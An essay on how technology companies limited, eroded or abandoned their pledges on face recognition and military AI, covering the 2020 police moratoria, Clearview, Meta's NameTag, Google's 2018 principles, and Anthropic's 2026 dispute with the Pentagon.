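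A grant from the department for basic research can serve a military purpose even if no weapon ever uses the results. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia respond to the argument that researchers can accept such money because basic research serves no particular purpose. They cite a study by David Gray Widder and colleagues of the department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. It found signs that proposals for basic research had a better chance if they fitted the department's objectives. Some calls openly asked for long-term relationships with universities, or for students trained to work in defence.

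Not every researcher is in a position to refuse. Tenured professors can influence research agendas and choose their partners, but junior researchers depend on the funding their supervisors bring in, and foreign students may face additional risks if they protest. Redmon was also a student when he stopped, but he had won awards at two major conferences and could move to another laboratory at his university.

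## Company limits on face recognition

Joseph Redmon could stop only his own work, and other people soon developed YOLO further. A large company has more to withhold because it can refuse to sell a finished product. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within four days that they would limit their face recognition business. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd had spread across the United States, and civil liberties groups had long warned that false matches could lead to unjust arrests.

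Much of the earlier criticism concerned Rekognition, an image analysis service sold by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* describes a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. A disproportionate number of them were people of colour. Amazon answered such findings by pointing to the similarity threshold, the score above which a customer treats two faces as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so the error rate depends partly on how carefully the police set the threshold.

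### Three promises in June 2020

IBM moved first, on 8 June. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) quotes a letter to Congress in which the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He also opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Peters' *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (2020) reports a broader commitment, made in a statement to The Verge, to stop developing and researching the technology as well. The words "general purpose" in the letter left room for IBM to build a system for a single customer, which ending development would rule out.

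Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using Rekognition. Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a law on the subject "grounded in human rights". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), he added that no US police department was then a customer. Microsoft therefore gave up only possible sales. In 2019, however, Smith had said that the company had refused to sell a Californian agency face recognition for its patrol cars and body cameras.

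Microsoft's promise did not mention federal agencies. Within days, the ACLU published emails showing that the company had tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

Smith thought Congress had to act because promises like his could not solve the problem. In remarks quoted by Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*, he said people would be no safer if every responsible company left the market to others "not prepared to take a stand". Critics argue that restraint is useless because other sellers will step in, but Smith concluded from the same risk that restraint should last only until a law bound every seller. Fortune (2020) reported that some critics called Amazon's pause a public relations stunt and expected the company to lobby for weak rules.

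### How Amazon reads its moratorium

In May 2021, Amazon extended its one-year moratorium "until further notice", according to the Reuters story *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The Associated Press noted that Amazon gave no reason. The AWS service terms of May 2026 still include the moratorium.

The terms are narrower than the announcement, which covered police use of face recognition without limiting it to one feature or to criminal investigations. The terms bar police departments from using Rekognition's "face comparison feature" in connection with criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms. The copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and the wording about criminal investigations appeared from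 26 June, about two weeks after the announcement.

The wording mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop found an FBI project called Tyr in the Justice Department's list of AI uses. The FBI was starting to customise Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. The entry did not mention face recognition, but the FBI had reportedly begun testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage in 2018, and neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the new project included it. S.T.O.P. (2024), a privacy group in New York, accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium.

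Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and said that many of Rekognition's features have nothing to do with faces. Rekognition does have separate functions for finding objects and analysing faces, and each requires its own permission, so the FBI could search for guns without comparing faces. When Computer Weekly also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI, Amazon repeated that it applied to "police departments" and did not answer the question.

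The terms themselves suggest that federal agencies are exempt. Just before the moratorium, AWS sets out conditions for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone takes action that could affect a suspect's civil liberties.
- The agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition.
- It may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency.

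AWS defines these agencies as government bodies whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, a definition that fits the FBI. If the moratorium covered all of them, the conditions would currently apply to none of them. AWS may be keeping the conditions for when it lifts the moratorium, but an investigator who read the contract could reasonably conclude that some agencies are allowed to use face comparison now.

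In a more recent project, the US Marshals Service is considering using Rekognition on its prisoner records, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The software would compare each new prisoner's face with those already on file to find duplicate records. This is face comparison by a law enforcement agency, but Amazon could argue that the wording of its moratorium permits it, either because the Marshals are a federal service or because checking for duplicates is arguably not a criminal investigation. AWS did not comment on whether the project would break the moratorium.

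Amazon has also faced accusations abroad. In a British lawsuit, former employee Charles Forrest says the company sold Rekognition to UK police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies breaking the moratorium. In November 2026, The Guardian reported from leaked documents and military sources that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 (summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). The documents indicate that the army wanted to use Rekognition to analyse pictures of Palestinians. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* points out that the documents do not show that a match led to any particular arrest.

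The moratorium covers police departments, not armies, so this use would not break it. Amazon's response is a bigger problem for the moratorium, because AWS said it could not see what customers do on its systems. If so, Amazon can refuse to serve a police department, but it would struggle to notice if a department that had signed up to look for weapons began comparing faces.

AWS helps other companies sell surveillance tools to police. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes emails in which AWS staff promoted Flock's licence-plate tracking and Veritone's face tracking. They also offered to help agencies apply for grants. So a police department that cannot use Amazon's own face comparison can still buy a related product that Amazon recommends.

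None of these disputes has produced a documented case of an American police department using Rekognition's face comparison in a criminal investigation since June 2020, so the promise in the contract may well have held. Amazon still refers to the promise it announced publicly, but has weakened it by applying it to fewer agencies and uses than the public had reason to expect.

### IBM's contract and Microsoft's terms

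IBM's exit lasted about three years. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million with the British government for a biometrics platform with a face-matching function, for use by police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitments. The system would compare photographs of suspects with a database and could not process video, so nobody could use it to pick faces out of a crowd.

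That defence is valid for the letter to Congress, because a platform for one government is not a general-purpose product and matching a suspect's photograph is not mass surveillance. But the platform still conflicts with the statement to The Verge that IBM would no longer develop face recognition at all.

Microsoft has made its promise more specific. In 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to its face recognition service, and excluded US police departments. In 2024 it added a similar exclusion to the terms of the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. Those terms also forbid police anywhere in the world from using the models for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. A general-purpose model that accepts images might recognise faces even though nobody sells it as face recognition software. The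 worldwide rule was new, and it addressed this risk, which was overlooked in the 2020 promises.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What it left open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose face recognition, and to stop developing it | Under the letter alone, systems built for one customer | Eroded |
| Amazon | To pause police use for a year | In the contract: other Rekognition features, uses outside criminal investigations and, apparently, federal agencies | Eroded |
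| Microsoft | To sell none to US police departments before a national law | Federal agencies and foreign police | Held |

Microsoft's record should be judged with some caution because the company had no police customers to lose. But it has stayed out of a market that its rivals were free to enter, and it has since broadened its promise. Smith's original promise also specified the product, the customers and the condition for ending it, which left Microsoft less room to reinterpret it than Amazon had with its own.

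### The law that Congress did not pass

Amazon had some reason to expect legislation in 2020. Democrats in Congress had proposed a police reform bill that would have restricted federal officers' use of face recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate did not. When Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021, Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* noted that no federal rules had passed and none appeared close. The United States still has no national law governing how police use face recognition.

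The moratoria therefore gave Congress time to legislate, which it did not use. The companies still deserve some credit. Amazon had promised only one year, and it could have pointed to the failure in Congress as a reason to start selling again. Instead, it kept a restriction with no end date, though a less burdensome one than the original announcement implied.

As Smith had predicted, the restraint of three well-known companies did not keep face recognition from the police, who could meanwhile buy it from companies that had made no such promises. The New York Police Department compares images of unknown people with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, and in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) it calls the technology a valuable tool for solving crimes. Biometric Update counts face recognition among nine "high-impact" uses of AI in the FBI's 2025 inventory. Immigration and Customs Enforcement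 uses an app with technology from the Japanese company NEC to identify suspected immigration offenders and, increasingly, protesters.

### Searching for strangers

The June 2020 promises concerned who could buy face recognition. Google and Facebook had earlier had to decide whether to build a service that could name a stranger from a photograph. Such a service could find almost anyone if it searched the whole web, while a police search of mugshots can find only people the police have already photographed.

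Google and Facebook both had the photographs and engineers needed to build face recognition tools. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built the technology but withheld it because of how people might misuse it. The reporter Kashmir Hill later revealed that Facebook engineers had demonstrated a phone strapped to the brim of a hat that called out the names of people in the room. Facebook did not release it. In December 2018, a few months after publishing its AI Principles, Google said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions.

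Clearview AI, a small American company, built the service anyway. Its software collected photographs from social media and other websites and turned each face into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. A police officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from. When Hill exposed the company in January 2020, it had more than three billion images, and hundreds of law enforcement agencies had used its service.

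Google and Facebook had refused to build face search, but they could not stop Clearview from copying photographs their users had made public. They did not demand that it stop until the news broke, and by then Clearview, like the users of MS-Celeb-1M, already had its copies. Their refusal did delay face search by several years, which lawmakers could have used to prepare.

Clearview is still in business. The US Marshals Service first disclosed its use of Clearview in 2024 and continued using it in 2025. The Justice Department describes a match as an "investigative lead" that officers must corroborate before they act.

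### Meta's deleted templates and NameTag

Facebook used face recognition on its own site to suggest friends to tag in photographs. In November 2021, just after its parent company took the name Meta, it announced that it would close this system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. But Meta kept the underlying software and said that face recognition could still be useful for narrower purposes, such as unlocking an account.

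By early 2026, Meta was preparing another way to identify people by their faces. On 4 June, WIRED reported that the app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses contained unreleased code, known inside the company as NameTag, for recognising people seen through the camera. Horne's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) reports that Meta had added core components as early as January. The app was on more than 50 million phones.

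SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) explains how the feature, NameTag, would have worked. The glasses would photograph a face, and the app would convert it into a numerical signature and compare that with profiles stored on the phone. If one matched, the wearer would see the person's name, and the person would not be notified. NameTag could analyse any passer-by's face but name only people with a stored profile, so the people it could identify depended on whose profiles Meta put on the phone. With profiles of a few dozen friends, it would be a memory aid. With profiles from every public Instagram account, it would come close to Clearview in its ability to identify strangers on the street.

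Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the feature "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision. Constantin reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) that the company had also said the feature "does not exist". Both statements are defensible if Meta meant that no customer could switch the feature on. Meta removed the code on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had led the protests, declared a partial victory.

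It could only be partial, because Meta had added the components through routine updates and could restore them the same way. The pressure has since moved to the courts and the Senate. In September, two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) describes what is probably the same case, a proposed class action that accuses Meta of taking millions of photographs from its social networks without consent to build and train the technology.

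In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into claims that Meta's glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta trains its AI on those images. They asked whether Meta had examined the glasses' effects on human rights, and wanted answers before Thanksgiving, as Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) reports.

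In 2021, Meta promised only to delete a set of data and close one feature, but many people took this as a decision to leave face recognition. Less than five years later, the company had nearly finished NameTag, a product that would have needed new templates. This does not prove that Meta broke its promise, because it does not show that the company kept the old templates.

### What biometric privacy laws changed

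Meta's decision in 2021 was also less voluntary than it looked. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to inform people and get their written consent before it collects their face templates. People can sue over a violation of their rights without proving further harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Illinois users sued Facebook over its tagging feature in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. Facebook announced the deletion nine months later. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over the same feature.

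The Illinois act also restrained Clearview, which had made no promise of its own. In 2022, Clearview settled an ACLU lawsuit by agreeing to deny most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed to stop serving all customers in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years. In a separate class action, Clearview had too little money for an ordinary payment, so it gave the people in its database a claim to 23% of the company's value, which means they gain if Clearview prospers. A judge approved that settlement in 2025.

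A feature from Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, allows a comparison between law and voluntary restraint. In September 2025 Ring announced Familiar Faces, which lets owners label the people who come to their door so that an alert can name a neighbour. Ring planned to launch it in December but to disable it in Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, which have stricter biometric laws. The company, the product and the date were the same everywhere, so differences in Amazon's values cannot explain where it held back. The moratorium did not cover Familiar Faces, because Ring's customers are households, not police departments.

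Amazon's contracts show the same influence. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024), which apply to Rekognition and other services, cite the Illinois act by name. AWS makes its customers responsible for obtaining any consent the law requires, which shifts much of the legal risk to them.

More local rules are following. On 26 May 2026, Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, barred businesses from using face recognition. In *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*, Maung (2026) calls the law one of the most restrictive in the country and connects it to a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans.

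The European Union has gone further than any American state in prohibiting Clearview's method. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a rule is harder to enforce against a foreign company. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined Clearview about €90 million in total under older privacy law. Clearview has no office in the EU, disputes that European law applies to it, and has resisted paying.

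The Illinois act covers private companies but exempts state and local government agencies and contractors working for them. Under the act, a shop in Chicago needs written consent to scan a customer's face, but the city's police do not. Illinois police lost access to Clearview only because the company agreed to this in its settlement, and that term expires in 2027.

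## Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, two years before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of face recognition, Google pledged not to build four kinds of AI application, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. The pledge covered every kind of AI, and Google made it in response to employee protests against Project Maven, a military programme that applied image recognition to drone footage. Google deleted the list in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful purpose.

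### Sorting drone video

American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, created a small team to fix this with AI. He wrote in his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), that the military needed to "move much faster". Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI On Intel Data* (2017) explained that the team's first job was to develop software to sort through the footage.

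According to the Department of Defense, the software would start by labeling 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. YOLO performs the same task. People still decided whether to strike, but the labels could help them choose a target.

Google supplied AI for Project Maven. The Washington Times (2018) reported that by early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. In the letter's opening, reprinted in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), the employees demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

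The employees expected to hear that other companies would do the work anyway. They answered that Microsoft and Amazon's involvement made the project no less risky for Google, because its motto ("Don't Be Evil") and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). Their argument was about Google's own conduct and reputation, so it did not depend on whether Google's withdrawal would stop the programme. They also warned that Maven would make it harder to hire talented people. More than a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report that Asaro cited in a statement supporting them.

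In early June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, AI News reported. The protest had succeeded at Google, and Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* describes employees at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce raising similar questions about their own companies' military work.

Maven continued with other contractors. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, lists Palantir, Anduril and Amazon Web Services among the later ones, and says the Pentagon credits the programme with helping to find targets for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

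### What Google ruled out

Days after the decision on Maven, Pichai published a set of AI Principles. In the announcement, Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.
- Weapons, and anything else that mainly serves to injure people or directly helps someone to do so.
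- "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms."
- Anything with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The pledge allowed more military work than the employees had asked for. Google said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording might even have allowed Maven, since the principal purpose of software that labels drone footage is arguably not to injure anyone. But Google at first interpreted the pledge more strictly than its wording required. A Google representative told The Verge that the company considered Maven "non-offensive", but would probably have stayed out of it if the principles had already existed.

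The phrase "gather or use" in the surveillance clause is broad enough to cover software that analyses footage somebody else recorded, as Maven's did. But the clause rules out only surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and Google did not say which norms it meant.

Google's pledge not to build technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" excludes very little if the norms are what governments commonly do, but a great deal if they are human rights standards. BloombergQuint's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) pointed out that China surveils its own citizens and that Barack Obama had allegedly approved spying on the German chancellor. In *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Google to confirm the stricter meaning by naming the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of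 human rights standards for surveillance.

The word "accepted" is a problem under either reading. EFF noted that there was no settled view of how human rights law applies to many uses of AI. A new technique may have no accepted norm to violate, so the clause is weakest for the fastest-moving technology. ARTICLE 19's *Google* also pointed out that companies often collect data for ordinary business reasons and that police can later require them to hand it over, so a promise not to build surveillance technology leaves much surveillance unaffected.

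Google also kept sole authority to interpret the clause. EFF wanted independent review, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how anyone would hold Google to the pledge. Microsoft's 2020 promise was easier to check because it named a product and a type of customer. By 2024, Google's *AI Principles* also warned, below the four exclusions, that "this list may evolve".

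### Contracts signed under the pledge

Google's principles led it to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, wrote this openly partisan account of the company's military work. Google might not have won the contract, but few of the companies and researchers who practised restraint in computer vision passed up anything so large. In December 2018, Google also declined to sell general-purpose face recognition.

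In 2021 Google and Amazon Web Services signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities. Google said Nimbus was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

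The pledge covered deployment as well as design, which weakens any argument Google could make that renting out general-purpose computing is different from designing a weapon. A company that has agreed not to refuse a government customer also has little power to enforce a list of forbidden uses. The norm had eroded by this point, four years before Google withdrew the pledge. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees over sit-in protests against Nimbus.

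Turner's own campaign began with another customer, the US Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration agencies buy Google's cloud services. According to Turner, Google replied that the agencies use products anyone can buy.

### The list disappears

Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the four exclusions were still online on 30 January 2025. Google replaced them on 4 February. The new version of its *AI Principles* has three headings, on innovation, responsibility and collaboration, and no list of things the company will not do.

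| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No mention, only a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" those principles, and with "user goals" |
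| Risks and benefits | With a material risk of harm, go ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Develop AI where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

As the last row shows, Google still weighs benefits against risks. In 2018 it also had three exclusions that no benefit could override. Since 2025 it can in principle justify a weapon or a surveillance system by the same weighing as any other product.

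James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, did not mention the deletion. In Google's *Responsible AI*, they wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies now published their own principles. They described a global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should help governments support national security.

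Human rights groups objected within days. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a dangerous precedent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". In his *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025), Senator Edward Markey asked Pichai to describe in detail how Google would uphold it.

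Hassabis later told employees that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner replies that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. Turner is right about the text. Google can still turn down a particular contract, but it has withdrawn its promise to do so, so the norm counts as abandoned.

### What staff protest achieved in 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, including on classified networks. Google DeepMind employees had particular reason to object. Turner writes that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 on the promise that its AI would never be used for military purposes. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

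Turner thought one irreplaceable executive could do more than a hundred engineers. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules for Google to offer the military. Hassabis passed the draft to policy staff, who did not give Turner an assessment before Google signed. Dean did join a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival developer that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

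For a few weeks, the old protest seemed to have had a lasting effect. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven and might do something similar again. The new legal brief added to their doubts.

More than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, but Google signed anyway in April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* counts 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents among the employees who signed the request openly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the number of signatories later reached about a thousand.

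Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that get in the way of a lawful use. Legal experts say the government can carry out what amounts to mass surveillance without breaking current law, by buying personal data from brokers and having AI assemble it into profiles of Americans.

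Google may not learn what the military does with its models. Turner thinks the models run on isolated servers that send nothing back. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October, said that Google appeared to know little about these uses and to have no right to veto them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of BBC interviews. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts consistently and follows its AI principles.

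Several others left. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) covers a Google director's resignation. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, quit in October over the American and Israeli contracts. Dean left in August, though Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

The protesters won less than in 2018. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to lift its gag on former staff. Turner reports that Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that the company still refuses some obvious weapons work. The classified contract stayed in force. Turner infers from its weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but he could also have made the threat and Google refused to give in.

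### Why Google changed its mind

Fewer employees signed the 2026 letter than the 2018 one, and those who did had less leverage. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. Some employees had never heard of the 2026 letter. This evidence comes mostly from critics of the company, but it is consistent with the dismissals of 2024 and the outcome in 2026. It explains why Google could ignore its staff, but not why it wanted the work.

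Competition is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The 2018 letter already mentioned Microsoft and Amazon as participants, and Google still withdrew. More companies were working with the military by 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named eight companies when it announced agreements for classified networks. The other companies' agreements gave Google an excuse, and perhaps made it fear losing ground, but rivals were already willing to sell to the military in 2018.

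Government pressure over the 2026 contract is well documented. In January the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and it then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing. These events came about a year after Google deleted its list, so they can't explain the deletion. The only evidence that government pressure influenced the deletion in February 2025 is its timing. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) emphasised that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google may have expected the Pentagon's demand, but this is a guess.

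That leaves the beliefs Manyika and Hassabis gave as their reasons. Their claim that AI had become a general-purpose technology is partly persuasive, because Google no longer designs each application its customers run. That would justify rewriting the list as conditions of use, but not removing it, because Google's terms of service still forbid ordinary customers certain uses, and Microsoft bars police from using general-purpose models for some kinds of face recognition.

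Their belief that democracies must win a contest over AI better explains why Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in particular, and Hassabis has repeated it to staff. The belief is also convenient for a company that could win military contracts. The documents best support this belief as the motive for the 2025 deletion, and the Pentagon's ultimatum as the reason for the 2026 contract. Google's employees also had less leverage than before, which made both decisions easier for the company.

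## Anthropic's limits on military use of its models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused the "any lawful use" clause that Google accepted in April 2026. It insisted on two limits in its contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In response, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up some actual or potential face recognition sales in 2020 but faced no retaliation on this scale.

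### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. By January 2026 Anthropic had lifted many of its usual restrictions for the Pentagon, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The two limits had been in place throughout, and the Pentagon still granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

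That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Both are terms of use, separate from its safety framework.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He opposed fully autonomous weapons mostly because today's models aren't reliable enough, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons limit without contradicting itself once it trusted its models more. The surveillance limit is firmer, but it protects only Americans. Amodei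 supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so a system that profiled people in another country would not necessarily have broken that limit.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either of its written limits, and it couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do.

### Surveillance with records the government already has

Computer vision lets an agency review more camera footage than its staff could watch, and language models can do the same for written records. Amodei's example is data that the government can buy without a warrant, including detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. A location history might show that somebody parks near a certain church every Thursday, and a browsing record might show that the same person reads about immigration law. Neither record reveals much alone, but a language model can read both, work out that they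 concern one person, and write a summary that also draws on the agency's other records.

An analyst could do this too, but only for a few people. If each profile took a day, a million profiles would take 4,000 analysts a year of 250 working days. Software can run many copies at once, so the cost of staff no longer limits surveillance that the law allows. During the negotiations, Anthropic also raised the practical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

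Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He and Amodei probably meant different things by "surveillance". A promise of lawful use rules out surveillance if the word covers only collecting what the law protects, but permits a great deal of it if the word also covers assembling profiles from purchased records.

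### An ultimatum and a blacklist

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

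President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, using two laws. One defines such a risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and cited the company's "increasingly hostile" manner in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

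### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic on 27 February and announced his own Pentagon deal hours later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also claims stronger safeguards than Anthropic's contract had. But OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and its original limits mostly refer to existing law.

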